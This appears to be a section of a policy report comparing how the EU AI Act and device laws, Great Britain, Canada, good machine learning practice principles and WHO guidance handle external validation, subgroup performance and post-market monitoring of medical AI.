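The AI Act "already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). This timeline was updated in October 2026. The main dates for medical devices are as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Already in force | The MDR and IVDR, Article 4a, and a mild duty to support staff in learning about AI |
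| 1–2 August 2027 | Deadlines for the European Commission to publish guidance on combining the AI Act with device law, and to specify which overlapping duties it will limit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices, a year later than originally planned |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were on the market before |

Some emergency triage systems may have to comply sooner, because the act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use and duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027. A product like the German ambulance triage model that Roller and colleagues tested might have to comply eight months before an ordinary diagnostic device.

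Many existing products will be exempt for longer. A device already on the market in August 2028 has to comply only if its design then changes significantly. According to the European Union, selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same model. This encourages companies to launch early and then change as little as possible, which is a poor incentive when an AI model needs retraining to close a performance gap. The 2030 deadline limits the problem if it covers software for public hospitals.

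The EU has also debated whether the AI Act's high-risk duties should apply directly to medical devices. The act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, which include the MDR and IVDR. For products under Section B, lawmakers have to write similar requirements into the product law instead. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. Medical Device Network reports that the European Parliament backed such a move by a large majority on 26 March 2026.

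The July amendments did not include the move and shifted only machinery to Section B. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both sets of requirements to continue side by side, and its position won, according to the industry group MedTech Europe.

The question is still open because the Commission's proposal belongs to a separate revision of the MDR and IVDR. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council of the EU reported that Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a final text, so medical devices could still leave Section A before the high-risk duties apply to them.

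MedTech Europe argues for a move because one set of rules would spare companies duplicate work. Health Action International argues in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it. For subgroup testing, that objection is strong unless the revised MDR copies the AI Act's provisions on bias and accuracy by group, which the current MDR lacks. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the July changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

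### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. AI devices come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from EU rules older than the MDR. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Some diagnostic software that would need a notified body in the EU falls into the lowest class in Britain, where the company itself declares that the product complies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to put more software in higher classes.

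Since 16 June 2025, the MHRA has held companies to stricter rules on collecting data on devices in use and reporting serious incidents. But incident reports are a poor way to find gaps in performance between patient groups. If a model misses 15% of ill patients in one group and 30% in another, each missed case looks like an ordinary error, and the pattern appears only when someone adds up the cases by group.

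The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work through problems in testing and monitoring new AI devices before the agency settles its rules. NHS hospitals have a separate legal duty, under the Equality Act 2010, to consider how their decisions affect people of different ages, sexes and races. Like the American Section 1557 rule, this duty does not specify how to test a model.

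In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to propose a new framework. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). These people and organisations chose to respond, so the figure does not measure opinion across the health service.

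The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include a staged rollout of new AI tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares the staged approach to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. The recommendations are not binding. The government will respond separately, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

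Staged authorisation could help with small subgroups if the regulator required results for each group before the next stage. The first-stage hospitals could pool their results and collect enough ill patients from a small group much sooner than any of them could alone, as long as doctors also checked a sample of the patients the software cleared.

### Canada

Canada's device law is binding, but the detailed expectations for AI are in guidance. Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, published in February 2025, covers devices in classes II to IV, the classes that need a licence before sale.

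The guidance is unusually direct about demographic groups. Health Canada wants companies to apply "sex and gender-based analysis plus" throughout a product's life. This general Canadian government method checks how a policy or product affects different people, and the "plus" covers characteristics beyond sex and gender, such as age, race, ethnicity and disability. Companies should consider whether their data represent these groups and, where relevant, analyse the clinical evidence separately for them.

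Sex and gender can affect a multimodal model in different ways. Hormones and body size may change a scan or a blood result, while expectations about men and women may affect which tests a doctor orders. Health records often have only one field for both sex and gender, so a company that finds a performance gap between men and women may be unable to tell which caused it.

Health Canada also expects companies to describe their training and test data, explain how they managed bias and plan how they will monitor the model after sale. Companies can include a predetermined change control plan, much as they can in the United States. The guidance is not law, but the regulator can ask for more evidence or refuse a licence, so a company needs a good reason to omit the subgroup analysis.

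### International principles and the World Health Organization

In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA agreed on ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025.

Several of the original principles bear directly on the problems in multimodal studies:

- Training and test data should be independent, and developers should consider dependence through shared patients, shared equipment and shared sites.
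- Data should represent the intended patients by characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, in samples of adequate size.
- Tests should take account of important subgroups, the clinical environment, the measurements that go into the model and possible confounding factors.
- Users should receive information on how the model performs in appropriate subgroups.
- Developers should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining.

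The principle on independence comes close to recommending external validation, since drawing training and test data from the same hospital is an obvious source of dependence. The principles' attention to measurements is also relevant to multimodal models, although they do not cover fusion or missing data types. They are voluntary and give no number for "adequate size".

In *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023), the World Health Organization (WHO) explicitly recommends external validation. It advises regulators to consider asking for tests on an independent dataset that represents the population and setting where the system will be used. It also suggests closer monitoring of high-risk systems after they enter use. This guidance is clearer than anything in the EU's two laws, but it is not legally binding.

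A second WHO document, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health: Guidance on large multi-modal models* (2024), covers general-purpose systems that accept inputs such as text, images and video and can produce more than one type of output. These include chatbots that read X-rays, but generally not small networks that fuse a CT scan with laboratory values, so the guidance does not apply to many of the models that researchers call multimodal.

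WHO recommends that governments require independent audits of general-purpose models after release, once they are used on a large scale, and that the results be published by user characteristics such as age, race or disability. Auditing after release makes sense because the developer can't test every medical use in advance. But a chatbot's user may be a doctor asking about a patient, so results by type of user would not necessarily show whether the model works less well for some patients.

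The EU's AI Act partly addresses general-purpose models in medicine. A hospital or company that turns a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool can become legally responsible for it as the provider. The original developer must then supply information on known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms, which would leave the hospital or company to find those limitations by itself. These provisions apply to medical devices from August 2028.

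| Jurisdiction or body | Binding? | External data | Results by subgroup | Monitoring after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: MDR | Yes, now | Not explicitly required; evidence must suit the intended patients | Not explicitly required | Required |
| EU: AI Act | Yes, for medical devices from August 2028 | Not explicitly required; data must reflect the setting of use | Accuracy for specific groups in the technical file | Required once the high-risk duties start |
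| Great Britain | Device law yes, AI recommendations no | Not explicitly required | Not explicitly required | Required, with stricter rules since June 2025 |
| Canada | Device law yes, 2025 guidance no | Representative test data expected | Expected where relevant, by sex, gender and other characteristics | Incident reports required, monitoring plan expected |
| Good machine learning practice | No | Independence from training sites to be considered | Advised for important subgroups | Advised |
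| WHO | No | Recommended by name | Recommended in audits of large multimodal models | Recommended |
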